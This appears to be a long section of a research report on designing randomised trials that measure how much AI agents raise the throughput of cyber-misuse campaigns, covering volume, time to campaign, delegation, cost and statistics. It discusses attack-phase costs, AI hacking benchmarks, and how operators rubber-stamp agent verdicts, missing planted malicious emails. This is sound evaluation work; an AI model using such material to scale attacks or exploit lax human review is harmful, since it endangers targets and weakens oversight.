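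The gain of 6.5 also depends on the agent making no mistakes. It made none on the 93 emails in Bono's collection, but only 11 of those were malicious. With a less accurate agent and a higher share of malicious emails, Bono calculates a gain of 3.1. That is still large, but if the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, it would close the user's report without an analyst checking it.

Asking people to review everything would catch only some of these mistakes. Bono planted malicious emails that the agent appeared to have judged harmless. Analysts who saw the agent's verdict missed 46% of them, while analysts without the agent missed 17%. The same could happen in a misuse trial, where operators who nominally check an agent's work may accept much of what it tells them. If they do, their answers about whether they reviewed each step would overstate how much they supervised the agent.

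Bono's calculation can't show how analysts would behave if they actually skipped most of the queue. They might check the flagged emails more carefully, or start to trust the agent and check them less. Another arm in which analysts reviewed only the flagged emails would have tested this. Any trial of what happens when people leave agents unsupervised could include a similar arm.

METR's newest design moves closer to measuring output relative to the human attention it takes. In the pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active human time to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly assigned them to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

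Both groups had AI, so nobody had to work without it, but the result shows only how much better one model is than another. The time limit also covered only active time, so participants didn't use up their allowance while an agent worked unattended. But everyone had a single task, so they could use saved time only to improve the same program. If METR gave participants a queue of separate tasks and the same eight hours of attention, it could count how many each person finished.

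## Which outcomes would capture volume, speed and unattended work?

A trial could fill most of the gap by recording how many operations each person completes, how long a whole campaign takes, and how much of the work people leave to agents. Most of these measures come from robotics, software engineering and tests of AI agents. Combining them in a misuse trial is a new proposal, so nobody yet knows how well they would work.

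Researchers could measure volume, speed and unattended work from one log of events. Each entry would record the time, the operator, the operation, whether a person, an agent or an automatic script performed it, and what happened. The clock should be outside the agent's control. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) tested agents that carried out research projects unattended. In three of its five runs, the agent mistook an old message for a new one and extended its deadline by up to 260 seconds, so the researchers took all timings from separate management records.

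### Operations per operator

The main measure of volume is:

operations per operator = completed operations that meet the quality standard ÷ number of operators

Every participant gets the same amount of time, such as a week, and averages include those who complete nothing. Researchers need to know when each operation started and ended, how much human attention it took, and whether an independent judge accepted the result.

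A measure that counts only correct work can still reward carelessness. The main score in Bono's trial was the number of malicious emails an analyst correctly identified per minute. Analysts could not raise it by rushing through the queue and calling everything harmless, but they could have raised it by calling everything malicious. Bono therefore also reported precision, the share of "malicious" verdicts that were right.

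For operations, the equivalent is to report attempts, success rate and attention time along with the total completed. One person may complete ten operations in 12 careful attempts, while another takes 200 careless ones. With these figures, researchers can calculate volume uplift and efficacy uplift separately.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines volume uplift more broadly, by multiplying the number of attempts per attacker by the number of attackers. A trial can't estimate the number of attackers, because researchers decide how many people take part. If AI doubled both numbers, total attempts would quadruple, but a trial would detect only the doubling in attempts per attacker.

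Participants in a trial can also run out of tasks. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave 16 developers two sets of six small coding jobs, with 20 minutes for each set. The developers could run several AI agents at once, and for one set they also had a dashboard for supervising the agents. The dashboard raised the number of jobs completed per minute by 63%, but the average number completed rose by only 36%, from 4.19 to 5.69. With the dashboard, 14 of the 16 developers finished all six jobs, so a throughput trial needs more tasks than anyone can finish in the time allowed.

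The study also did not require anyone to review or merge the code, and extra work piled up at review in the firms that Chen and Stratton studied. Researchers should count an operation as complete only when its result is usable.

Attention time is the hardest entry to collect. METR estimated active time from typed messages, which leave out much of the time people spend working out what an agent has been doing. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of people supervising drones, allowed five seconds for this on top of the 33 seconds of a typical manual takeover. Catching up with an agent that has worked for hours could take much longer.

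Olsen and Goodrich suggest giving people a second task, such as mental arithmetic, and measuring how much they complete. Someone who does more arithmetic while the robots perform equally well is probably giving the robots less attention. The arithmetic could reduce throughput, so a trial might use it with only some participants.

The number of agents someone runs can help explain their output but is a poor substitute for measuring it. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) compared 2,124 runs of coding agents, some of which could divide their work among sub-agents. Letting agents do this increased token use, but its effect on success varied between tools and tasks.

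### Time to campaign

The time to campaign is the elapsed time from the first instruction until a set number of targets is reached:

time to campaign = time of the last success required − time of the first instruction

Researchers have to choose the number of targets beforehand, log the time of every success, and separate setup from running time. Setup is work that later operations can reuse, such as writing instructions for the agents. It may continue after the first operation starts, because an operator might have to fix those instructions partway through the campaign.

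*MatHarness* (2026), a paper about agents that do research in materials science, divides human interventions in a similar way:

total interventions = one-time setup + oversight of each run

The first time the agents hit a technical problem, the researchers added the solution to reusable instructions so that the problem would not recur. The paper treats oversight of each run as the real measure of autonomy, because the setup effort per campaign shrinks towards zero as campaigns accumulate. That makes sense for a laboratory that will use the same system for years, but an attacker may run only one campaign, in which case setup could be most of the effort. Olsen and Goodrich similarly note that engineers may spend far longer reprogramming a robot than the robot spends working alone.

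Timing both the first operation and the tenth shows whether the setup was worthwhile. Someone who builds an automated workflow may finish the first operation long after someone who works by hand, and then complete the next nine much faster. If researchers timed only the first, automation would look like a waste of effort. If they timed only the tenth, they would miss what the automation cost to build. Automation starts to save attention overall once the number of operations exceeds:

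break-even number = extra setup attention ÷ attention saved per operation

People without AI also get faster with practice, so researchers should time the first and tenth operations in both arms.

Time to campaign can mislead if researchers leave out people who never reach the target. Long and colleagues reported that developers who finished all six jobs in both conditions took an average of 12.4 minutes with the dashboard and 15.9 without it. Only eight developers finished without the dashboard, so the comparison leaves out at least half the sample, including everyone who could finish only with the dashboard. A trial should keep unfinished campaigns in the data and use a statistical method that can handle them. Publishing the time of every success would also let readers see whether a target of five or 20 would have changed the result.

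Elapsed time also depends on delays that have little to do with the operator's or the model's ability. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, agents worked for 6.5 to 11.7 active hours before producing a first draft, but one run also spent 6.3 hours waiting for usage limits to reset. An operator with a subscription that had higher limits might have avoided that wait. If researchers log the reason for each pause, they can estimate how much faster a better-funded operator would be.

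### Delegation

No single number describes delegation well, because an operator can hand over nearly all the steps and still make every important decision. Four measures cover most of what matters:

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Steps per instruction | Steps that agents complete ÷ instructions that a person gives |
| Interventions per operation | Human inputs after an operation starts ÷ operations attempted |
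| Longest productive unattended stretch | Longest time without human input in which agents keep completing steps at a set minimum rate |
| Delegated decisions | Consequential decisions that agents make ÷ all consequential decisions |

Agent software usually records *tool calls*, which are single actions such as opening a file or running a command, but counting these as steps can easily inflate the number of steps per instruction. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested several models on the same 39 hacking exercises. GPT-5.5 solved 94% of them with an average of 21 tool calls per attempt, while DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 86% with an average of 145. If one instruction started each attempt, a count of tool calls would suggest that the person using DeepSeek had delegated about seven times as much work, although both users had handed over the same exercises.

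Researchers can avoid this by dividing an operation into milestones beforehand, as Hong and colleagues did with their laboratory tasks, and counting each milestone once however many actions it takes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes a related problem, which is that a random sample of tool calls over-represents long jobs because they contain more calls.

A count of human interventions has to exclude automatic messages. The five unattended research runs received 19 automatic messages in total after they started, mostly to restart agents that had reached a usage limit. Counting these as human would give an average of 3.8 interventions per run, when the true number was zero.

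The average number of interventions can also hide how many operations needed none. If nine operations need no interventions and one needs 20, the average is two, even though 90% ran unattended. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) offers a better summary, the share of tasks completed with no more than *k* interventions. Setting *k* to zero gives the share completed without human help. The paper's other measure, the total number of interventions, covers only tasks that succeeded. A misuse trial should also include failed operations, because they take up the operator's time too.

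People who delegate more to an AI agent can also intervene more often. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it act without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while highly experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have stopped approving each action in advance and started stepping in when something went wrong. A log should therefore record approvals and interruptions separately.

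The length of an unattended stretch is meaningful only if the agents are getting something done. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down increases the time it can go without attention, because the robot takes longer to reach the point where it needs help. Conversely, a faster AI model may complete the same work in a shorter stretch. Researchers should report how many steps the agents completed as well as how long they ran.

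The longest unattended stretch can also be unrepresentative. In Anthropic's data, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026, but the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Reporting a typical stretch alongside the longest would show whether someone routinely leaves agents alone or did so only once.

Decisions are harder to count than steps because most actions have no serious consequences. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls it sampled were irreversible. Someone who made every irreversible choice and left the rest to an agent would therefore have delegated 99.2% of the actions. Before the trial, researchers would need to list which decisions to count, such as which target to choose, whether to continue after a setback and when the work is finished.

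Studies would also need to check whether the operator really made the decisions, because people who see an agent's verdict may simply accept it, as Bono found with planted emails. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long people take to approve a proposal and how often they edit or reject one. A fast approval alone is weak evidence that the operator just accepted the verdict, because an expert may recognise a good proposal at once. A more direct test is to insert a few clearly wrong proposals, block them from taking effect, and see whether the operator notices.

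### Cost per successful operation

Money provides a common unit for attention, model use and failed attempts. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, propose a simple formula:

cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ chance of success

If each attempt costs $10 and one in five succeeds, a success costs $50. If no attempt succeeds, the cost is infinite. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which may not hold for repeated attempts on one target. Suppose an agent always succeeds against half the targets and never against the other half, still at $10 per attempt. An attacker who will accept any target pays $20 per success on average, but one who needs a particular target either succeeds for $10 or never succeeds, whatever they spend.

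A model that rarely succeeds can also have a low cost per success. In the first tests by Kassianik and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost, at $0.42 per exercise solved, compared with $1.16 for GPT-5.5. But it refused about 91% of attempts and solved only 9% of the exercises. The refusals cost very little, so they barely raised its cost per success. Readers need the success rate too, to see that the cheapest model was of little use to an attacker.

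These figures also leave out people's time. For a misuse trial, the full cost would be:

cost per successful operation = (attention hours × hourly rate + model and tool costs) ÷ successful operations

Attention hours include setup. The hourly rate is a matter of judgement, so researchers should publish the hours separately from other costs to let readers apply their own rate.

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) consider the cost of each phase of a cyberattack. They argue that the main danger of advanced AI in cybersecurity is that it could make expensive phases cheap. They also distinguish "throughput uplift", an increase in the speed and scale of attacks, from an increase in attackers' skills.

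The framework has four stages. The researchers first chose seven typical kinds of attack, drawing on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Next, they looked for bottlenecks, the phases attackers find hardest. They then selected tests of the skills needed in those phases. Finally, evaluators would combine measures such as time, success rate and the ability to repeat a task across several targets into a "cost differential score" for the model.

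Ten security experts at Google estimated what each phase of an attack costs without AI. For each of 13 major past attacks, they estimated the days of work and other expenses a typical Google expert would need to repeat it. The researchers converted the days into dollars using a salary of $500,000, and defined a bottleneck as any phase that used at least 10% of an attack's total resources. Preparing the tools was one of the most common bottlenecks and took about 36% of resources on average.

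Those estimates are for a single attack, and the bottleneck may be different in a campaign. Suppose an attack costs $100,000, including $36,000 to prepare tools that the attacker can reuse without changes. Ten attacks then cost $36,000 plus ten times $64,000, or $676,000. Halving the preparation cost would reduce the cost of a single attack by 18%, but the cost of the campaign by less than 3%. Halving all other costs would reduce the cost of the campaign by 47%. A trial that recorded costs for the first and tenth attacks would show which phases remain expensive after the attacker has built the tools.

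The framework allows for repetition across targets, but the 2025 paper's results are solve rates on separate challenges, with no human operator. The model tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved one of the 12 hard challenges. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) reports that by November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of 12 hard challenges on a benchmark based on the framework, but none of 13 newer ones from start to finish.

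Solve rates like these don't translate directly into dollars, so Google asked experts to estimate the cost of each phase and how much of it AI could automate. A trial that logged attention time and spending by phase could replace some of those estimates with measurements.

### Two operators, one week

In an invented example, two library volunteers each spend a week translating leaflets from the same long queue, aiming for ten acceptable translations. Volunteer A supervises agents closely during the day. Volunteer B spends Monday writing detailed instructions, then starts agents on ten leaflets at 5 p.m. each day from Monday to Thursday and leaves the agents to work overnight. On Monday night B's agents get stuck in a loop and complete nothing, so B spends three hours on Tuesday repairing the instructions. On the other nights the agents finish at 2 a.m.

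Each leaflet has ten steps and five consequential decisions. The log runs from 9 a.m. on Monday to 5 p.m. on Friday.

| Log entry | A: close supervision | B: agents overnight |
|---|---|---|
| Leaflets attempted | 16 | 40 |
| Leaflets accepted | 12 | 14 |
| Attention for setup | 1 hour | 11 hours |
| Attention while running | 35 hours | 9 hours |
| First accepted leaflet | Hour 4 | Hour 34 |
| Tenth accepted leaflet | Hour 79 | Hour 83 |
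| Human instructions | 160 | 50 |
| Interventions, included above | 128 | 20 |
| Steps that agents completed | 144 | 300 |
| Tool calls | 1,440 | 9,000 |
| Consequential decisions | 80 | 150 |
| Decisions that agents made | 20 | 135 |
| Longest unattended stretch | 30 minutes | 16 hours |
| Longest productive unattended stretch | 30 minutes | 9 hours |
| Model costs | $60 | $380 |

The two volunteers rank differently depending on the measure. On delegation, the volunteer who left more to the agents ranks higher. The full cost counts attention at $30 an hour.

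| Measure | A | B | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted leaflets | 12 | 14 | B |
| Success rate | 75% | 35% | A |
| Accepted leaflets per hour of attention | 0.33 | 0.70 | B |
| Time to first accepted leaflet | 4 hours | 34 hours | A |
| Time to campaign of ten | 79 hours | 83 hours | A |
| Steps per instruction | 0.9 | 6 | B |
| Interventions per leaflet attempted | 8 | 0.5 | B |
| Longest productive unattended stretch | 30 minutes | 9 hours | B |
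| Delegated decisions | 25% | 90% | B |
| Model cost per accepted leaflet | $5 | $27 | A |
| Full cost per accepted leaflet | $95 | $70 | B |

B's total is only 17% higher than A's, because B made 2.5 times as many attempts but had less than half the success rate. B also used 20 hours of attention, compared with 36 for A, so B had much more time left for other work. Someone who saw only the totals would miss this difference and might conclude that the two ways of working were nearly equivalent.

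A reaches ten accepted leaflets four hours before B, but this lead would probably disappear in a second campaign. B could reuse the instructions and start the agents on Monday evening. At five accepted leaflets a night, the rate it managed on Wednesday and Thursday, B would have ten by 2 a.m. on Wednesday, or hour 41. A would save only an hour of setup and would still need about 78 hours.

B makes up for its extra setup sooner when the measure is attention. While the agents were running, A spent about 2.9 hours of attention per accepted leaflet and B spent about 0.6. B needed ten more hours of setup but saved 2.3 hours per leaflet, so it would break even at about 4.4 leaflets and have used less attention in total from the fifth accepted leaflet.

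Counting tool calls instead of completed steps would make the difference in delegation look about three times as large. B's agents made 180 tool calls per instruction and A's made nine, a ratio of 20, while the ratio for completed steps is 6.7. Two thirds of B's tool calls came from the loop on Monday night. The longest unattended stretch also came that night, and the agents achieved nothing during those 16 hours.

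The share of decisions that A left to agents may be higher than the recorded 25%. A approved 60 decisions that the agents proposed, and the log counts all of them as A's own. If tests with deliberately bad proposals suggested that A approved 40 of them without checking, the share would rise to 75%, close to B's 90%. The two volunteers would then differ much more in how long they sat at the screen than in who made the decisions.

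The two cost measures also rank A and B differently. B's agents used far more computing, so B is more than five times as expensive as A when only model costs count. When the cost of human attention is included, B is about a quarter cheaper than A. B has the lower full cost whenever an hour of attention is valued above about $14.

A trial still needs one main outcome, and accepted operations per operator is probably the best choice, provided everyone has the same limit on attention. Delegation is less suitable because it can be high when nothing gets done, as it was on B's first night. Time to campaign depends heavily on the number of targets researchers choose, and cost depends on the value they put on an hour of someone's time. The other measures are most useful for explaining why one person completed more operations than another.

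## How should the groups, tasks and statistics of such a trial be arranged?

A trial could measure accepted operations per operator by giving everyone the same working week and the same large pool of harmless simulated targets, and varying only the AI they can use. Parts of this design already exist. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend comparing people alone, AI alone and people with AI, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets out 33 guidelines for planning and analysing such trials. The large pool, the randomised limits on attention and the overall combination are new proposals that would need a pilot.

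### The targets and the week

Researchers should first decide what kind of actor the trial is about. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues that the concept of uplift becomes clearer once researchers have described the actor, including their motives and resources. A description such as "a lone novice with a laptop and $500 for model use" would determine whom to recruit and how much computing to allow.

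A simple version of the trial runs from 9 a.m. on Monday to 5 p.m. on Friday. Operators can give it up to 40 hours of attention and may leave software running overnight. They choose targets in any order and can work on several at once. Each target is a simulated organisation on a closed network with invented data, and an independent check determines whether an operation meets the standard.

The pool of targets must be larger than anyone could finish, even with AI. In the earlier example, an operator made 5 attempts a week without AI and 40 with it. If each target allowed one attempt, a pool of 20 would limit the volume uplift measured over a week to fourfold, when the true figure was eightfold. A pool of 100 would leave room for unusually fast operators.

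Researchers could check the size by running agents on the pool before anyone takes part. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a suggestion from an expert, in one of the 16 interviews described earlier, that agents could serve as extra participants in pilot studies. Agents could cheaply expose tasks that break or that someone can pass without doing the work.

The similarity of the targets matters as much as their number. If all 100 were copies of one system, one set of instructions would work on all of them and throughput would be very high. Operators could reuse nothing if the targets had nothing in common, and the trial would then miss much of the benefit agents provide. Researchers could build ten families of ten related targets and compare the first operation in each family with the later ones to see how much of the gain comes from reuse.

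Every operator needs a fresh copy of the pool, because agents in RAND's retest picked up progress that other agents had left behind.

It is hard to know whether results on harmless targets predict results on real ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest describing each task by features such as the expertise and time it requires, then testing whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar tasks. The minimum correlation they recommend, 0.25, is low, because uplift on one task would then explain only about 6% of the variation in uplift on the other. Their example list of 18 features includes potential scale but not how much of the work on one target carries over to the next. A throughput trial would need to add that feature.

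### What the four groups compare

Researchers would randomly assign operators to one of three groups and run agents without an operator as a fourth group. The accepted operations in this table are invented.

| Group | What it has | Accepted operations in the week |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Web search, ordinary software and scripts | 4 |
| Chat assistant | The same, plus a model that answers questions but can't act | 6 |
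| Supervised agents | The same, plus agents that the operator directs | 24 |
| Agents alone | One standard instruction from the researchers, and no operator | 8 |

Dividing 6 by 4 shows that AI advice raised output by 50%. Dividing 24 by 6 shows that directing agents produced four times as much as asking for advice, provided both groups used the same model. Total uplift is 24 divided by 4, or 6.

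The comparison with agents alone shows what the operator contributes. Vaccaro and colleagues measure this with a *synergy ratio*:

S = (performance of people with AI) ÷ (the better of people alone and AI alone)

Here S is 24 ÷ 8, or 3. If the agents had completed 30 operations alone, S would be 0.8, and the operators would have been reducing the agents' output.

Output in the agents-alone group also depends on how many agents the researchers pay for, since twice as many could attempt roughly twice as many targets. The comparison is fair only if the group has the same computing budget and the same limit on concurrent agents as an operator in the supervised group.

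The group without AI should be free to write and run ordinary scripts. If they had to do everything by hand, some of the gains measured for AI could be ones that older software would also provide. All the human groups also need the same screen for starting and tracking operations, because Long and colleagues found that a better dashboard can raise output by itself. The 2026 guidelines recommend giving the control group an identical interface with the AI features turned off.

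### Do agents make human participants unnecessary?

Testing agents without human participants is far cheaper and faster than recruiting people, and researchers can repeat the test whenever a new model comes out. Repeating it matters because models improve quickly. The newest models in RAND's trial were roughly nine months old when RAND published the results. At the rate Help Net Security reports, the cybersecurity tasks that models can complete would become about 3.8 times as long in that time.

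People using AI may also make it look weaker than it is, as happened in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Models working alone often did better there than novices using them, even though the models had only one attempt at each question.

But a test of agents alone can't measure uplift, because it has no group of people without AI. It also can't show how much attention an operator would need to pay, or how many agents one person could keep productive. Steps that people still handled in Anthropic's 2026 cases, such as choosing targets, could limit throughput long after agents can do the rest.

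The standard instruction is another weakness. The results would overstate what novices can do if researchers write a better instruction than a novice would, and understate it if agents get stuck on a problem that an operator would fix in minutes. Paskov and colleagues warn that agents may behave in systematically different ways from people, and recommend using agents to help design trials rather than as the final evidence. Aguirre and colleagues want studies of people working with AI to be a standard part of testing cyber capabilities.

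The synergy ratio could help settle this disagreement, though measuring it requires some human trials. If several trials found a ratio close to one, testing agents alone would be a good substitute for testing supervised agents, and researchers could test people only occasionally. If the ratio were three, operators supervising agents could achieve three times as much as tests of agents alone would suggest.

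Researchers could also reuse results from participants who worked without AI, since people's abilities should change much more slowly than the models do. This would save money, but the comparison would no longer be fully randomised, because researchers would have recruited the groups at different times.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from a model's scores on cheaper benchmarks and using human trials as spot checks. There are too few trials to do this well. Their review lists only nine public evaluations of harmful tasks and gives an uplift ratio for five of them, and the tasks are as different as drafting plans and completing a cybersecurity challenge.

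For now, it would make sense to test each major model with agents alone and recruit people again when the agents' output has, say, doubled since the last human trial.

### Separating the model from the way people use it

A factorial trial would separate the effects of the two changes that RAND made between its studies by randomly assigning each operator to one of four combinations. The figures are again invented.

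| | Chat assistant | Supervised agents | Gain from agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 5 | 10 | 2 times |
| Newer model | 6 | 24 | 4 times |

The newer model raises output by only 20% when people use it as a chat assistant, but multiplies it by 2.4 when they use it to direct agents. A trial with chatbots alone would therefore show little difference between the two models. Switching from chat to agents doubles output with the older model and quadruples it with the newer one. This difference is an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one change depends on the other.

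A trial needs about four times as many people to measure an interaction as precisely as an average effect, the same multiple as in the 2026 guidelines. Researchers estimate the average effect of agents by comparing half of all the operators with the other half. To estimate the interaction, they must calculate the effect separately for each model, using half as many people each time, which doubles the variance of each estimate. Subtracting one effect from the other doubles the variance again. If the interaction is only half as large as the average effect, detecting it as reliably takes about 16 times as many people.

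Including an older model in every new trial avoids relying on comparisons with earlier trials, which can be misleading because trials of the same model can produce different results. Testing only the newer model might be cheaper. In the review by Vaccaro and colleagues, the trial that Anthropic published with Claude 3.7 Sonnet found an uplift of 2.1 on a planning task. A later Anthropic trial on the same kind of task found an uplift of 1.5 for that model. If a newer model had scored 2.1 in the later trial, a reader comparing that score with the earlier trial's result would have wrongly concluded that there was no progress.

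### Randomising attention

If operators choose how much attention to give each operation, comparing those who give a lot with those who give a little can mislead. Someone who spends ten minutes on each may be more skilled than someone who spends an hour, or may have picked easier targets. Researchers could avoid this by randomly assigning the number of hours each operator can work during the week. When the hours run out, the operator's screen would lock, but any agents or scripts would keep running.

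METR's pilot on a fixed research task limited everyone to eight hours of active time. Varying the limit would show how output changes with attention, as in this invented example:

| Hours allowed | Accepted operations without AI | Accepted operations with agents | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 20 | 2 | 20 | 10 |
| 40 | 4 | 24 | 6 |

Uplift is six for someone who works on the campaign full time but 20 for someone with five spare hours a week, so a trial that gave everyone 40 hours would understate how much AI helps people with little time. In the table, going from 20 hours to 40 with agents adds only four accepted operations, so attention is no longer the main limit, and the operator may be running short of agents or suitable targets.

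The limit would be hard to enforce perfectly, because people can plan their next instructions when they are not working. It would also divide the sample into smaller groups. Researchers could keep the groups larger by using only two limits, such as 10 and 40 hours, and applying them only to the groups with no AI and with supervised agents.

### Operators are the unit of analysis

A throughput trial can produce thousands of attempts from a few dozen people, which makes it easy to overstate the evidence. Attempts by the same operator tend to succeed or fail together, because they share that person's skills, instructions and mistakes. The usual correction is:

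design effect = 1 + (attempts per operator − 1) × within-operator correlation

Suppose 50 operators each attack 20 simulated targets, and the correlation between attempts by the same operator is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3, or 6.7, so the 1,000 attempts provide about as much information as 1,000 / 6.7, or 149, independent ones. If 30% of attempts succeed, the margin of error is about 7.4 percentage points, compared with 2.8 if researchers wrongly treat every attempt as independent.

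More operators help much more than more attempts:

| Operators | Attempts each | Total attempts | Equivalent independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 149 |
| 50 | 40 | 2,000 | 157 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 299 |

Even with unlimited targets, 50 operators could never provide the information of more than about 167 independent attempts.

The formula assumes that everyone makes the same number of attempts, which is unlikely when the trial is designed to let fast operators make more. If the standard deviation of attempts per operator were as large as the average, the design effect would rise to about 12.7, and the original 1,000 attempts would be equivalent to only 79 independent attempts. The correlation of 0.3 is also an assumption. The 2026 guidelines recommend that researchers report the correlation they find, which would let later teams plan with a measured value.

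Targets create a similar problem because a hard one is hard for everybody. Zhang and colleagues faced this when they compared participants' written responses. They used a *mixed model*, a regression that allows for differences between people and between questions. A throughput trial could do the same for operators and targets.

### Counts that vary from person to person

The main outcome avoids the clustering problem because each operator contributes one number, their total of accepted operations. The simplest statistical model for such a count is the Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. It fits events that happen independently at the same average rate for everyone, but operators' rates are likely to differ greatly.

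Suppose half of the operators with agents average 8 accepted operations and the other half average 40. The overall mean is 24, and a Poisson model sets the variance equal to the mean. The actual variance is 280, of which 256 comes from the difference between the two halves and 24 from chance. With 50 operators, the Poisson model would give a margin of error of 1.4 operations, but the true margin is about 4.6.

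A *negative binomial* model allows for the extra variation:

variance = mean + k × mean²

In this example k is about 0.44. If k were zero, the model would reduce to the Poisson model. Agents may well increase k, because the quality of a set of instructions affects every operation that uses it.

Counts can still provide much more information than a rare pass-or-fail outcome, such as the main one in the trial by Hong and colleagues. If people without AI average four accepted operations and k is 0.5, then under a standard approximation, 57 operators per group would give a 95% chance of detecting a doubling, even with a strict significance threshold.

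This advantage disappears if the targets are too hard. If people without AI averaged only 0.1 accepted operations each, the trial would need about 660 people per group by the same calculation. The pool therefore needs some targets that people can complete without AI and some harder ones that leave room for AI to help. Reporting results by difficulty would show whether AI let people do harder operations or only more of the easy ones.

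### Operators who never finish the campaign

Time to campaign needs a method that can handle operators who don't reach the required number of successes before Friday evening.

In a hypothetical trial, ten people without AI and ten with agents each try to complete ten operations within 40 hours of work. Only two people without AI succeed, after 30 and 34 hours. Eight people with agents succeed, after 20, 24, 34, 35, 36, 37, 38 and 39 hours. AI helped four times as many people finish, but the average time among finishers is 33 hours with AI and 32 without it. Comparing only these averages would wrongly suggest that AI slowed people down slightly. The AI group's average includes its slower finishers, while similar people in the other group never finish and so are left out of the average.

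*Survival analysis*, which medical researchers developed for patients who are still alive when a study ends, includes every operator and records those who haven't finished by hour 40 as taking longer than 40 hours. Half of the operators with agents finish by hour 36, while fewer than half of those without AI finish within the 40 hours. Researchers could also cap everyone's time at 40 hours and compare the averages, which are 34.3 hours with agents and 38.4 without AI.

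Many survival studies summarise the difference between groups as a *hazard ratio*, which compares how likely people in each group are to finish at any given moment if they haven't already. A single ratio works best when the advantage stays roughly constant, which is doubtful here because operators who spend a day writing instructions may fall behind at first and then overtake everyone else. A graph of the share finished over time, with the capped average, would describe the result better.

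The standard methods assume that participants who quit early would have done about as well as those who stayed. That assumption fails when an operator gives up because the campaign is going badly, so it would be safer to count that operator as not having finished.

### How strong should the evidence be?

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if a difference at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time when AI has no effect. The 2026 guidelines recommend a stricter threshold of 0.5% (p < 0.005) for new claims about what AI causes, because the field is young, researchers have many choices in how to analyse their data, and an early false positive could influence later work and policy. The guidelines allow a looser threshold for direct replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group.

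Vaccaro and colleagues worry more about missing a dangerous model than about raising a false alarm. They keep the 5% significance threshold but want the chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, called the study's *power*, to be at least 95%. They also advise against strict corrections for testing several hypotheses, because these can hide real risks.

The table shows what each choice would require in the example above, where people without AI average four accepted operations and the trial is designed to detect a doubling.

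| Significance threshold | Power | Operators per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80% | 23 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 38 |
| 0.005 | 80% | 39 |
| 0.005 | 95% | 57 |

Applied separately, the strict threshold and the high power each add about the same number of operators, and a trial could satisfy both with 57 per group. It could use fewer if only a larger effect would cause concern. Vaccaro and colleagues use a fivefold uplift as an example, for which the same formula gives about ten operators per group, though the approximation is unreliable for groups that small.

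The guidelines suggest planning for a difference of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when the expected effect is unknown. For an ordinary test score, this would require roughly 170 to 300 people per group at the strict threshold, even with 80% power. Half of the studies covered in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues had 110 or fewer participants in total.

The stricter threshold is best suited to claims that AI increased throughput. To show that a model is safe, researchers would need the whole range of plausible effects to lie below a limit set before the trial. Failing to reach the stricter threshold would not be enough. Researchers should also name one main comparison in advance, such as supervised agents against no AI, and treat the others as supporting evidence.

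### Keeping the groups comparable

Control participants who secretly use AI distort a throughput trial more than a trial that scores a single task as pass or fail, where each of them can add at most one success. If people average 4 accepted operations without AI and 24 with agents, the true uplift is sixfold. But if one in ten control participants secretly uses agents, the control group's average rises to 6 and the measured uplift falls to fourfold.

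Paskov and colleagues list several remedies, including restricted laptops, blocked websites and an amnesty after the trial in which people can admit to using AI without penalty. Some of the experts they interviewed would remove participants who broke the rules. The guidelines instead recommend *intention-to-treat* analysis, which keeps everyone in their assigned group. That seems better as the main analysis, because people who cheat are probably unusual and removing them would undo some of the benefit of randomisation. Researchers could use the admissions in a second analysis to estimate how much cheating reduced the measured effect.

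Payment affects both effort and cheating. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, suggest bonuses for reaching milestones because attackers are often highly motivated. They warn, however, that bonuses also encourage people to break the rules. Most participants in Zhang and colleagues' written tasks earned an hourly wage with no bonus, so they had little reason to cheat but also less reason to push themselves. A throughput trial probably needs bonuses, because people may otherwise stop launching new operations once they feel they have done enough. To limit cheating, researchers should then hold the sessions on site and monitor the control group's devices closely.

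The opposite problem is people who refuse to work without AI. After this undermined its follow-up study of programmers, METR (2026) listed possible changes, including shorter and more intensive experiments, higher pay and fixed tasks. A throughput trial already has a fixed pool of tasks, so nobody can hold back the ones where AI would help most. But it also assigns each person, rather than each task, to a condition, which METR warns could put off those who rely on AI most. Researchers could ask people to agree before the draw to join whichever group they are given, pay all groups equally and offer the control group access to AI afterwards.

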